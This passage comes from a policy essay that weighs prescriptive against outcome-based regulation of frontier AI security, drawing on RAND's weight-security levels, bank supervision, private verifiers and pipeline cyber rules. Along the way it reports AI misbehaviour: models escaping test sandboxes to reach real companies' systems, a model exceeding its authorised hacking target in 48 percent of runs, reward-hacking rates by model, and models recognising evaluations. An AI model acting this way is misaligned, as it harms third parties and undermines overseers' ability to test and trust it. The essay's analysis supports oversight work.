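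Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a rule known in advance should shape conduct more than a standard whose meaning emerges later. The break-even sum leaves out this effect, the cost of the safeguards to the firm and, most importantly, the harm to society. Suppose that a theft of weights would cost society $10 billion, and that the rule locks in a slightly worse safeguard than firms would have chosen themselves. If this raises the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points a year, the expected loss rises by $20 million a year, which is more than the $12 million the rule saves. If the rule instead forces one careless firm to adopt a safeguard it would have skipped, the benefit could be just as large. For the most dangerous systems, getting the safeguard right matters far more than the cost of writing or applying the law.

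Kaplow's argument supports precision, but a rule can specify an outcome, such as a car's braking performance, as precisely as it can specify a safeguard. Regulators therefore need another reason to prescribe safeguards. In AI security, the reason is usually that nobody has a test of the outcome as cheap and reliable as a braking test.

### Which safeguards are ready

RAND interviewed about 30 experts for its 2024 study of how to protect model weights, and where they agreed and disagreed is a useful guide to what a law could prescribe. They largely agreed on what the study's two lowest security levels should contain, differed over details at level 3, and disagreed fundamentally about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

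**Hardware-backed access keys** belong to level 2. A hardware key is a small device that uses a stored cryptographic secret to prove who is logging in. If a fake login page tricks an employee into typing a password, the thief still lacks the device, which will not respond to the fake page's address. RAND would require keys for anyone with access to the weights, the code that can reach them or the settings that protect them. The speaker in *Security* guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3. If so, a law requiring keys would demand little change from most of them and would mainly affect any laboratory that had fallen behind.

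A legislature could require these keys today, but it should leave the finer details to a regulator. For example, RAND suggests that staff authenticate again after a gap of about 60 seconds, and there is no particular reason to fix that number in a statute. The law would also need a separate provision for automated programs and AI agents, which log in to the same systems but cannot press a button on a key.

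**Two-person control** means that no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. At level 3, RAND would have at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, similarly requires dual authorisation of critical operations on the most sensitive models. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were among those who advised on the draft.

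That is enough agreement to require two approvals for copying weights and for changing the code that guards them. The rule has to name those actions, because a training run reads the weights continually and nobody could approve each read. It should not set how many people may have access. RAND's benchmark lets 20 people make copies, but some of its experts thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

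A limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights is further from ready. One version in RAND's study allows up to 50 approved researcher accounts, each with a limit of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or five if a compressed copy a quarter of the size still worked. Better compression could therefore make a limit that looks safe today unsafe. The experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

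**Isolated test environments** became an obvious candidate for prescriptive rules after the incidents of 2026, in which models reached real companies' systems during hacking tests. Existing security standards offer limited help here. The isolation in RAND's study is meant to protect weights from thieves, not to confine a model that is trying to hack something. The level 5 draft comes closer because it would confine experiments run by AI models to a network with no outside connections. But Thiergart and colleagues say that this version contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

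One narrow rule seems ready to become law: before a developer tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, someone must check from inside the test environment that it has no unplanned route to the internet. A blanket ban on internet access during tests would go too far, because some tests need it. The check should have caught the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke out of an environment that its designers had isolated. For now, the law should not specify how strong the isolation must be.

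**Incident-reporting deadlines** depend least on the technology. RAND proposes that firms report severe breaches, even suspected ones, to law enforcement, but sets no time limit. ARI would give developers four business days to tell the government about important changes in how far they have automated their own research, but asks only for "prompt" reports of safety incidents. A legislature could reasonably choose three days or five. Setting a deadline matters more than its exact length, because a company told to report "promptly" may finish its own investigation first.

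It is hard to decide when a reporting deadline should begin. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test records, and one dated from months earlier. A deadline that began at discovery would have required no report until someone searched. Firms that search less will also find fewer incidents to report, so a reporting rule needs a second rule that makes firms review their records at fixed intervals.

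### Safeguards that cannot wait for agreement

If a safeguard takes years to build, waiting until experts agree on it may mean it comes too late. The level 5 draft concentrates on such safeguards, including secure buildings and specialised hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and warn that nobody can add these protections at short notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating its own research before any laboratory reaches level 5.

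A legislature could not simply enact the same draft, because it leaves some problems unsolved and some of the hardware does not yet exist in the required form. It would require any large transfer between the secure sites that hold weights to travel on encrypted physical media. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and the draft lists the problem as unsolved. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for this.

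Lawmakers could prescribe the preparation but not the final design. They could require a developer to reserve a site that meets the building standards for secret government work, or to tell chip makers what security it needs by a certain date. An inspector could check both. If the threat proved smaller than feared, the developer would have wasted some money but would not have had to reorganise its research.

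### Rules that go out of date

Schuett and colleagues, who would start with principles for most duties, warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated. For example, the RAND study's sample password rules include changing passwords every several months, which NIST had advised against since 2017, partly because people forced to change their passwords tend to choose weaker ones. If a legislature had copied that rule into law, firms would now have to follow it against NIST's advice.

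The usual remedy for outdated rules is to schedule revisions, but the regulator has to be required to follow the schedule. Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The regulations set outcomes and let the plants choose how to meet them, so even outcome-based regulation can become outdated if firms rely on official guidance that nobody updates.

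A sunset date, on which a rule expires unless someone renews it, puts more pressure on officials. ARI would end its whole proposed regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is far too long for an individual safeguard. Nine years before 2026, researchers had only just published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Two or three years would suit a technical control better. Expiry is also risky. When the chemical regime's legal authority lapsed in 2023, the government could no longer enforce any of it. It would be safer to let the detailed rule expire but keep a general duty of security in force.

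A third remedy, used in the payment-card standard, lets a firm replace the prescribed safeguard if it can show that another works at least as well. The regulator then needs some of the expert judgement that prescription was supposed to avoid, but only for the firms that ask to substitute. Those firms bear the burden of proof, so they can't switch merely to avoid the expense of the prescribed safeguard.

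Some reformers want requirements that can only become stricter. If that rule applied to particular safeguards, obsolete ones could never be removed. ARI avoids this problem by letting technical requirements relax as long as the margin of safety does not shrink. This remedy also depends on a regulator with expertise, because someone has to judge whether different safeguards give the same margin.

### Box-ticking and shared weaknesses

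A firm can meet every requirement and still be easy to steal from. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework may lead an organisation to focus on a predefined list instead of its own security needs. With two-person control, for example, the second person might approve 200 requests a day without reading them, and the log would still look perfect. The checks can fail too. Mitch and colleagues describe evaluations of the scanning tools used to certify businesses under the payment-card standard. Some tools missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates.

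Regulators can partly address this by testing whether a safeguard works as well as whether it exists. For example, an inspector could submit a fake request to copy the weights and see whether the second approver refuses it. The law can also state that its list is a minimum, so that a firm that knows of a weakness cannot defend itself by pointing to a completed checklist. Firms would be free to do more than the list requires but would have little reason to. A regulator can give them a reason by raising the minimum when a leading firm shows that something better is practical, as ARI proposes. That could backfire if firms learned to hide their improvements to avoid having to pay for them everywhere.

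Requiring every frontier developer to use the same safeguard also creates a risk, because an attacker who defeats it once can try the same method on all of them. RAND cites an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service in which intruders obtained a single cryptographic key, used it to forge login credentials and got into accounts at dozens of organisations. Hardware security keys would not have helped the victims, because the forged credentials let the intruders skip the login.

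This objection is strong when a rule names a product but weaker when it names a function, because developers can all require hardware keys and still buy them from different makers. A rule can also prescribe variety. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row on links between secure sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. An inspector can count the layers, but judging whether they are independent takes an expert.

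## When is outcome-based regulation the better choice?

An outcome-based rule requires the result the public cares about, such as nobody being able to steal a model's weights, rather than layers of security that an inspector can count. The firm decides how to achieve it. This works best when an inspector can tell whether the firm has achieved the result and the firm knows much more than the regulator about how to do so, especially if the methods are still changing. Frontier developers do know more than regulators, and their methods change all the time. Judging the result is harder, because the worst failures are too rare for an inspector to measure security by counting them.

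### What firms know and officials don't

Regulators of earlier technologies could learn a lot without the manufacturer's help. They could buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, and use published science to predict how the next one would behave. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that regulators of frontier AI, by contrast, know mostly what the companies choose to tell them, because developers keep their methods secret and few outsiders can afford to build a comparable model and experiment on it. In 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers of very large models to report the results of their safety tests, but did not say which tests to run.

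Even a well-informed official would struggle to keep a detailed rule current. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases with its production safeguards off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A rule written in June could not have required this test, which did not yet exist. A duty to keep models within their authorised targets would have applied in June and would still apply once the test was obsolete.

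A legislature can require a result before anyone knows the best way to reach it. One of Hadfield's examples is that an AI model should not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Lawmakers could agree on that without knowing whether the best protection is to filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or monitor its users.

Letting firms choose how to meet a safety requirement also gives them a reason to look for better methods. Schuett and colleagues note that companies invented many of today's safety practices, such as OpenAI's method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A firm gains little from inventing a better safeguard if it must still install the prescribed one, but under outcome-based rules it keeps whatever the new safeguard saves. The same freedom lets a firm look for the cheapest thing that will pass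 for compliance, so much depends on how well someone checks that it has achieved the required result.

### Seven assumptions behind "principles first"

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles that set loosely worded outcomes, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how firms met these principles, while governments urgently built expertise. More specific rules would follow as good practice became clear. This advice rests on seven stated assumptions, and the case for detailed rules becomes stronger if some of them are wrong.

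| | Assumption | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Safeguards should follow the latest risk assessment |
| B | Many safety practices are still new | Nobody yet knows which ones to prescribe |
| C | Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices | The law should leave them room to do so |
| D | Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Someone must oversee them closely |
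| E | Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should do the work of finding safeguards |
| F | Regulators can judge a firm's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Officials should review what firms propose |
| G | Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Vague duties will not ruin them |

The first assumption has held up well. Hacking ability jumped between one OpenAI flagship model and the next, and the 2026 incidents surprised the companies whose models caused them.

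The claim that safety practices are new (B) is now only partly true. Experts agree on hardware keys and two-person approval for copying weights, so the law can prescribe those. Methods for measuring how models behave are less settled. AISI uses a language model to search the records of its tests for cheating. Its staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and they still treat its counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own counts of cheating, although people checked every case NIST reported. A regulator could reasonably require developers to look for cheating, but fixing the method in law would be premature.

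Developers are well placed to invent safeguards (C), since they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. Outsiders can still be good at finding faults. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside tester, received several versions of the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. In one version, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters for dangerous biology. That version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models tested this way had usually refused. SecureBio reported preliminary findings after four days, and OpenAI later supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester using only the public product would have missed the weakness. This supports letting developers choose their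 safeguards, provided that outsiders can examine each layer separately.

Misaligned incentives (D) are a good argument for oversight but give little reason to prefer one form of rule over another, as Schuett and colleagues concede. A firm that wants to cut corners can exploit a vague principle or follow the letter of a detailed rule while defeating its purpose.

Regulators' lack of expertise (E) is less of a problem in Britain than it was in 2024, as AISI's work shows. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is developing tests for advanced models. But Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the center has no legal authority to regulate. Regulators everywhere still lack information. For example, they could not have learned of the Anthropic incidents from victims who had not noticed them.

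Most frontier developers can surely afford the lawyers they need to comply with vague duties (G). But money does not protect a company from an official who blocks its main product without saying why, which ARI accuses the Trump administration of doing. Companies can cope with uncertainty more easily if the regulator must give reasons and they can appeal to a court.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a firm's practices more easily than they can write rules (F). It is plausible for many duties. An examiner who couldn't write a better security plan might still notice that a firm's plan omits contractors. Schuett and colleagues add that regulators can call on independent experts. But to decide whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is "acceptable", an examiner needs to estimate that risk, and there is no reliable way to do so for the rarest dangers.

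So the advice to begin with principles suits the testing and containment of models better than access to weights. Beginning with rules can also work. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules and added principles later.

### Failures that happen often enough to count

An outcome-based rule is easiest to enforce when failures are frequent. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by exploiting loopholes to get high scores without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of these results with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*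 (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With figures like these, a regulator could set a limit of, say, 5 percent and enforce it without knowing how the companies train their models. The limit would have to apply to each model separately, because a company's average can hide large differences between its models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon.

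A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating. If people gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million similar tasks a day, 0.8 percent would be 8,000 incidents a day. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each incident does. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has warned that the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. Still, cheating on ordinary tasks may be a warning sign. In research that Anthropic published in August, as described by InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

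### Failures too rare to count

Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe like this, because none has happened. A clean record still provides some evidence, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose a failure has the same chance, p, of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 percent:

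(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

When a test of n runs produces no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95 percent. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 runs with 0.3 percent. A result of 0 percent therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the number of runs.

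Suppose a law requires each frontier developer to keep its chance of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator relying only on the firms' track records would need about 30,000 firm-years without a catastrophe to show that they comply, which would take five firms about 6,000 years.

Ten years without a catastrophe at five firms make only 50 firm-years, which gives an upper bound of about 6 percent on each firm's annual risk. At that rate, there would be roughly a one in four chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the industry every year. A decade without a catastrophe therefore could not distinguish a safe industry from one that dangerous. Even this calculation overstates how much the record shows, because it assumes that the firms don't change. A developer's record from 2026 is weak evidence about the models it will be running in 2030.

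Tests on a model accumulate much faster than firm-years, since a company can run thousands in a day. But even a large number of tests can miss rare events. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, a trial of 30,000 runs would more likely than not find none.

Another approach is to break a catastrophe into steps and test each one. Suppose a thief has to get past three layers of security, and each layer has stopped 300 out of 300 simulated attacks. The upper bound on the thief's chance of getting past any one layer is then 1 percent. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is at most about one in a million. But if one administrator's password opens all of them, the real chance could be close to 1 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the layers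 are independent, and the 900 tests would not show this because each one tested only a single layer.

### How an outcome becomes a test or a plan

A regulator who cannot observe the outcome has to check something else, such as the result of a test that stands in for it. For example, a law that forbids AI from making biological weapons easier to build might, in practice, require a model to refuse nearly all of a set of dangerous requests. Such a rule is still outcome-based, but the outcome it measures is the model's score on the test.

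The regulator can also ask the firm to explain why its system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a new frontier model, developers might submit a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Because the firm has to analyse the dangers, choose safeguards and justify them, the law becomes largely management-based, even if it is labelled outcome-based.

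A legislature should decide openly whether a good test score is enough to comply. If it leaves the matter to the regulator, companies may find out only after an inspection. The wording of the outcome matters either way, because the regulator can use it to understand what the test is supposed to represent and to justify changing a test that no longer represents it.

### When the test is not the danger

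A test score can improve while the danger stays the same. If a developer knows the questions in advance, it can train a model to answer them well without improving its answers to similar questions, much as some carmakers designed engines to pass emissions tests. Gray Swan keeps the contents of its benchmarks private for this reason. It also runs public competitions in which people look for new ways to make models misbehave, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. A regulator that used one published test for years would lose the protection of both private questions and new attacks.

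The tester's access also matters. Hadfield notes that someone testing a chatbot from the outside cannot tell how often real users ask a given question, or how much of a safe answer comes from the model and how much from a separate filter. The tester also cannot easily tell which of several models produced the answer, or whether the company has since changed the model. To find out, an inspector would have to see the company's records and systems.

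A problem peculiar to AI is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its safety. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the model may have learned in training that certain kinds of task call for careful behaviour.

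Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, as happened when Anthropic's models treated real organisations as simulated targets. A regulator would therefore want to know how a model behaves when it is sure it is being tested, when it is sure it is not, and when it cannot tell.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can never be certain that the model has not detected the test. They can also compare test results with records of real use, as long as the company protects its customers' privacy. This comparison would soon show whether a test understated a failure as frequent as cheating, but it would show nothing about a catastrophe until too late. Regulators should therefore treat a good score as one piece of evidence in a safety case and be reluctant to let it excuse a firm from other duties.

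### Supervisors who know one firm well

Someone then has to decide whether this evidence is good enough, and bank supervision offers one way to do that for a small number of firms. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, question employees and attend internal meetings, and they work with the same company long enough to understand it. Similar teams for five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people, which a government could afford if it could hire them. Banks usually pay for their own supervision through fees, and AI developers could do the same.

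Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The US nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants, where they can look at the machinery. In AI, supervisors could do most of their work remotely, since most of the evidence is on computers. If they examine the weights, they should do so on the developer's premises, because a copy held by the regulator could also be stolen.

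Continuous supervision suits dangers that can arise between releases. For example, a developer might give an internal model access to its most sensitive systems months before any public launch. A supervisor who read the company's change records every week might catch that decision, which an annual inspection would probably miss.

A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see things as its managers do, or hope to work there later. They also have wide discretion and promise to keep what they learn confidential, so the public cannot easily tell whether they are too lenient. The usual remedies include assigning supervisors to a different firm at least every five years and making them wait before joining a company they supervised.

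Supervisors can also examine the same question at every firm at once. Bank regulators did this more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics said they had watched individual banks and overlooked the risks that connected them. The method would suit AI as well. A team that looked at only one developer would have had no reason to think Irregular's faulty test scenario affected other companies, but a review of testing contractors across the industry would have been more likely to find that several shared the problem.

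### A market in private regulators

If governments cannot hire enough experts, they could license private companies that can. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several independent verifiers, which turn those outcomes into detailed technical requirements. Every AI company covered by the law must choose a verifier and meet its requirements. The government considers a company in good standing as long as its verifier does.

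In the biological weapons example, the government would set the maximum acceptable increase in risk. Each verifier would devise its own methods for testing whether its clients' models exceeded that limit, and then run the tests. The government would check whether the methods achieved the outcome and could suspend or revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods failed.

Hadfield favors this arrangement partly because a verifier could raise private investment to pay for research into better ways to test and monitor AI, and could offer salaries that a government department cannot. Competition would reward verifiers that found cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. With several verifiers, a government could credibly threaten to close a bad one, because the others would still be there to regulate the industry.

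American stockbrokers already have a private regulator, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission does not judge it by outcomes, so its record provides little evidence about whether Hadfield and Clark's proposal would work.

Their proposal still leaves the government with a measurement problem, because it must judge verifiers by their clients' outcomes. Hadfield argues that a government can judge outcomes even if it does not know how to achieve them. This is true of some of her examples, such as self-driving car accidents, but much less true of catastrophes. Suppose a lax verifier has two clients, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, which is 100 times the limit in the earlier example. The verifier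 would still have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the government could not use that record to tell the lax verifier from an excellent one.

The market would also be very small. Hadfield says a field needs enough business for several verifiers to compete. With five frontier developers, each verifier might have one or two clients, and losing one could put it out of business.

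### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

Suppose two licensed verifiers charge the same fee, but one usually finishes in two weeks while the other takes two months and often asks for changes. A developer racing a rival to release a model has a reason to choose the faster one, whether it is fast because it is efficient or because it is careless. Because the verifiers know this, each has a reason to be a little more accommodating than its competitor, and the standard of verification may fall even if nobody takes a bribe.

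Hadfield accepts that verifiers will want to please their customers but argues that the threat of losing their licence limits how far they will go, because they lose their whole market if the government finds that they have failed. Rival verifiers also have a reason to report one that misleads the government. She thinks private verifiers would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public regulators, whose budgets depend on politicians and whose staff may also want jobs in the industry. Her argument may hold where failures are common, but the government would need some other way to catch a lax verifier where failures are rare.

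King, who supports a bill that would let the largest developers choose among licensed verifiers, is more confident. He expects companies to avoid any verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a verifier may be slow because it is thorough, and a company in a hurry would avoid it anyway.

Several remedies would help, although most have a cost:

- **Reports to the government at the same time as the firm.** King's preferred bill includes this. It prevents a company from burying a bad report or negotiating a softer one, but the company can still hire a gentler verifier next time.
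- **Conflict-of-interest rules.** Hadfield would require verifiers to be independent of the companies they regulate. Such rules can forbid a verifier to own shares in its client or sell it other services, but they cannot stop it from wanting the next contract.
- **Assignment by the regulator.** Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could use it to pay a verifier chosen by lot. This removes the incentive to please the client, but it also removes much of the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better.
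- **Limits on switching.** A developer could have to keep its verifier for several years unless the regulator agreed to a change. Hadfield wants switching to be fairly easy, because competition depends on it, but easy switching also helps a company to escape a strict verifier.

A regulator could also measure verifiers' skill. With a developer's consent, it might plant 20 known faults in the developer's systems and count how many the verifier reports. If one verifier reports six and its rivals report 17, the regulator has grounds to act before a disaster. The verifier must not know which inspection contains the planted faults, or it may behave better than usual, as a model may when it detects a test. Planting faults would reveal incompetence and some kinds of leniency, but not whether the verifier understood dangers that the regulator had never thought of.

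Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. A developer that met the standards of a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball also proposes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", in which the private bodies compete to be the most lenient. Because joining is voluntary, the standards can be only as strict as the legal protection is valuable. If the protection is worth $100 million a year to a company and meeting the standards costs it $150 million, the company will do better to stay out. The protection is worth most to firms that expect to be sued.

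### Making firms pay afterwards

Liability is the purest kind of outcome-based regulation because the law lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for the harm it causes. No official has to estimate the risk beforehand, and a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Liability for harm works badly when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million a year on removing the risk, although society would gain from spending up to $1 billion.

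Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and insurers might require better safeguards before covering a firm. But insurers' funds are also limited, and they would have to price catastrophes without a record of past losses. Victims may also struggle to prove their case. A hospital attacked with a stolen model would have to show which model the attackers used and that the developer's carelessness let them steal it. Liability is therefore more useful for ordinary failures, where the victim can identify the company responsible and the company can pay, than for disasters that would bankrupt it.

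## What happened when other industries chose one or the other?

Liability comes too late to prevent a disaster, so governments usually impose safety duties on dangerous industries in advance. They have tried both prescriptive and outcome-based rules, with mixed results. American pipelines are a useful first comparison because the same agency regulated the same companies in both ways, a year apart.

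### Pipelines

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The company shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline serving the East Coast for a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), and filling stations ran short of fuel. Colonial's chief executive later told the Senate that the attackers had logged in to an old remote-access account that needed only a password. No federal rule forbade such accounts. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had published security guidelines for pipelines, but companies did not have to follow them and the agency did not track which ones did.

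TSA can issue emergency directives without asking for public comment. Its first, in late May, made operators of critical pipelines name a security coordinator, report incidents, and look for gaps in their defences. The second, on 19 July, was prescriptive. *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), published by TSA's parent department, DHS, says the second directive required "an array of specified mitigation measures", along with a contingency plan and a yearly outside review of each company's network design. TSA kept the details of the measures secret.

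The industry objected immediately. Trade associations said the measures ignored differences between companies' systems and could disrupt operations. Ron Fabela of the security firm SynSaber complained that some requirements did not apply to pipelines at all, according to The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*. An industry witness told Congress that some deadlines could not be met, the Eno Center for Transportation reported. The measures were difficult partly because pipeline companies run both information technology, which handles email and billing, and operational technology, which controls the pumps and valves. An office laptop can install an update overnight, but restarting a computer that controls a pump may require stopping the flow of fuel.

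These critics had an interest in lighter rules, but the companies' requests to TSA suggest that their criticism had some merit. The directive allowed an operator to ask TSA to approve a different measure. TSA received more than 380 such requests, or nearly four for each of the roughly 100 operators covered, and called the number unprecedented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). But no operator told TSA that a requirement had disrupted its pipeline. Either the industry had exaggerated the danger or the alternative measures had helped companies avoid it.

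In December 2021 TSA revised the deadlines for installing software updates on information technology. In July 2022 it replaced the prescribed measures with four outcomes:

- The pipeline can keep operating safely if attackers get into the office network, and the other way round.
- Unauthorised people cannot get into critical systems.
- The operator detects threats and corrects anomalies.
- The operator installs security updates on critical systems promptly, setting priorities according to risk.

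Each operator had to write a plan for how and when it would achieve these outcomes and get TSA's approval for it. When TSA (2022) announced the change, its administrator said that "every company is different."

TSA calls this approach performance-based, but much of it is management-based. Once the agency approves a plan, the operator must carry out every measure in it and needs permission to change any of them. In effect, each company writes its own prescriptive rules. The directive also limits how operators can achieve the outcomes, requiring them to divide their networks for the first and use access controls for the second.

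A year later, TSA tightened its assessment requirements. Operators now had to get approval for a yearly assessment plan, report the results and assess every security measure at least once every three years, according to TSA (2023). They also had to test at least two objectives of their incident-response plans each year, with the staff who would carry out those plans. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) adds that, to keep up with new threats, TSA revised its provisions on which systems count as critical.

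The directives expire after about a year unless TSA renews them. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways, with a lighter reporting duty for some bus companies (TSA, 2024). The rule would cover about 293 organisations and cost them an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year each. Scott Gorton, a TSA official, described the idea as letting the operator "tell us how you're going to protect your systems", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA aims for harmonization in proposed surface transportation cyber rule* (2025).

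TSA had still not finalised the rule in June 2026, so pipelines remain under the temporary directives. The Congressional Research Service warned that the Trump administration's drive to cut regulation might delay the rule further. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimates that the paperwork, including a voluntary review programme, takes 80,231 hours a year. This is about 800 hours per operator, or less than half of one full-time employee's hours.

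The case is good evidence that a regulator can change the form of a rule quickly. TSA had prescriptive measures in place about ten weeks after the attack and replaced them a year later, which was easier because they were about to expire. Starting with prescriptive rules was also defensible, because requiring a second proof of identity for remote access would have closed the route the attackers used, and a regulator could see that without a year of consultation.

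We don't know whether either version made pipelines more secure. Tina Won Sherman, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them (Sherman, 2024, *Surface Transportation*). GAO had asked DHS to find out how widely transport companies followed those practices, but DHS had not done so by November 2024.

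The absence of another disaster would prove little. If 100 operators went four years without a shutdown like Colonial's, that would be a clean record over 400 operator-years. The upper bound of 3/n puts the true rate as high as 0.75 percent per operator each year, or three such shutdowns every four years across the industry, which is more than occurred before the directives existed.

### Other security regimes

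Other American industries have lived with one form of rule for much longer. The table draws on the cases that Mitch and colleagues compared.

| Regime | How it sets duties | A weakness that emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Detailed standards that the industry drafts and a federal regulator approves | A 2019 review found that the cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recommended practices |
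| Payment cards | 12 detailed requirements, with substitutes allowed | Some scanning tools used to check businesses missed known flaws |
| Defence contractors | Specified security controls | Firms vouched for themselves, and audits in 2019 found basic controls missing |
| Chemical plants | 18 outcomes and a security plan | Officials did not review the cybersecurity guidance for over a decade, and legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
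| Health records | Mostly flexible duties based on each provider's own risk assessment | The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |

Defence contractors had to install a prescribed list of security controls, while health-care providers had wide freedom to choose their own. In both cases, the government at first largely took organisations' word that they complied. When officials audited samples, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password, and many health-care providers without basic safeguards for electronic records. Neither kind of rule did much good while compliance went unchecked. The Pentagon responded by requiring independent assessments of many contractors, and it kept the prescribed controls.

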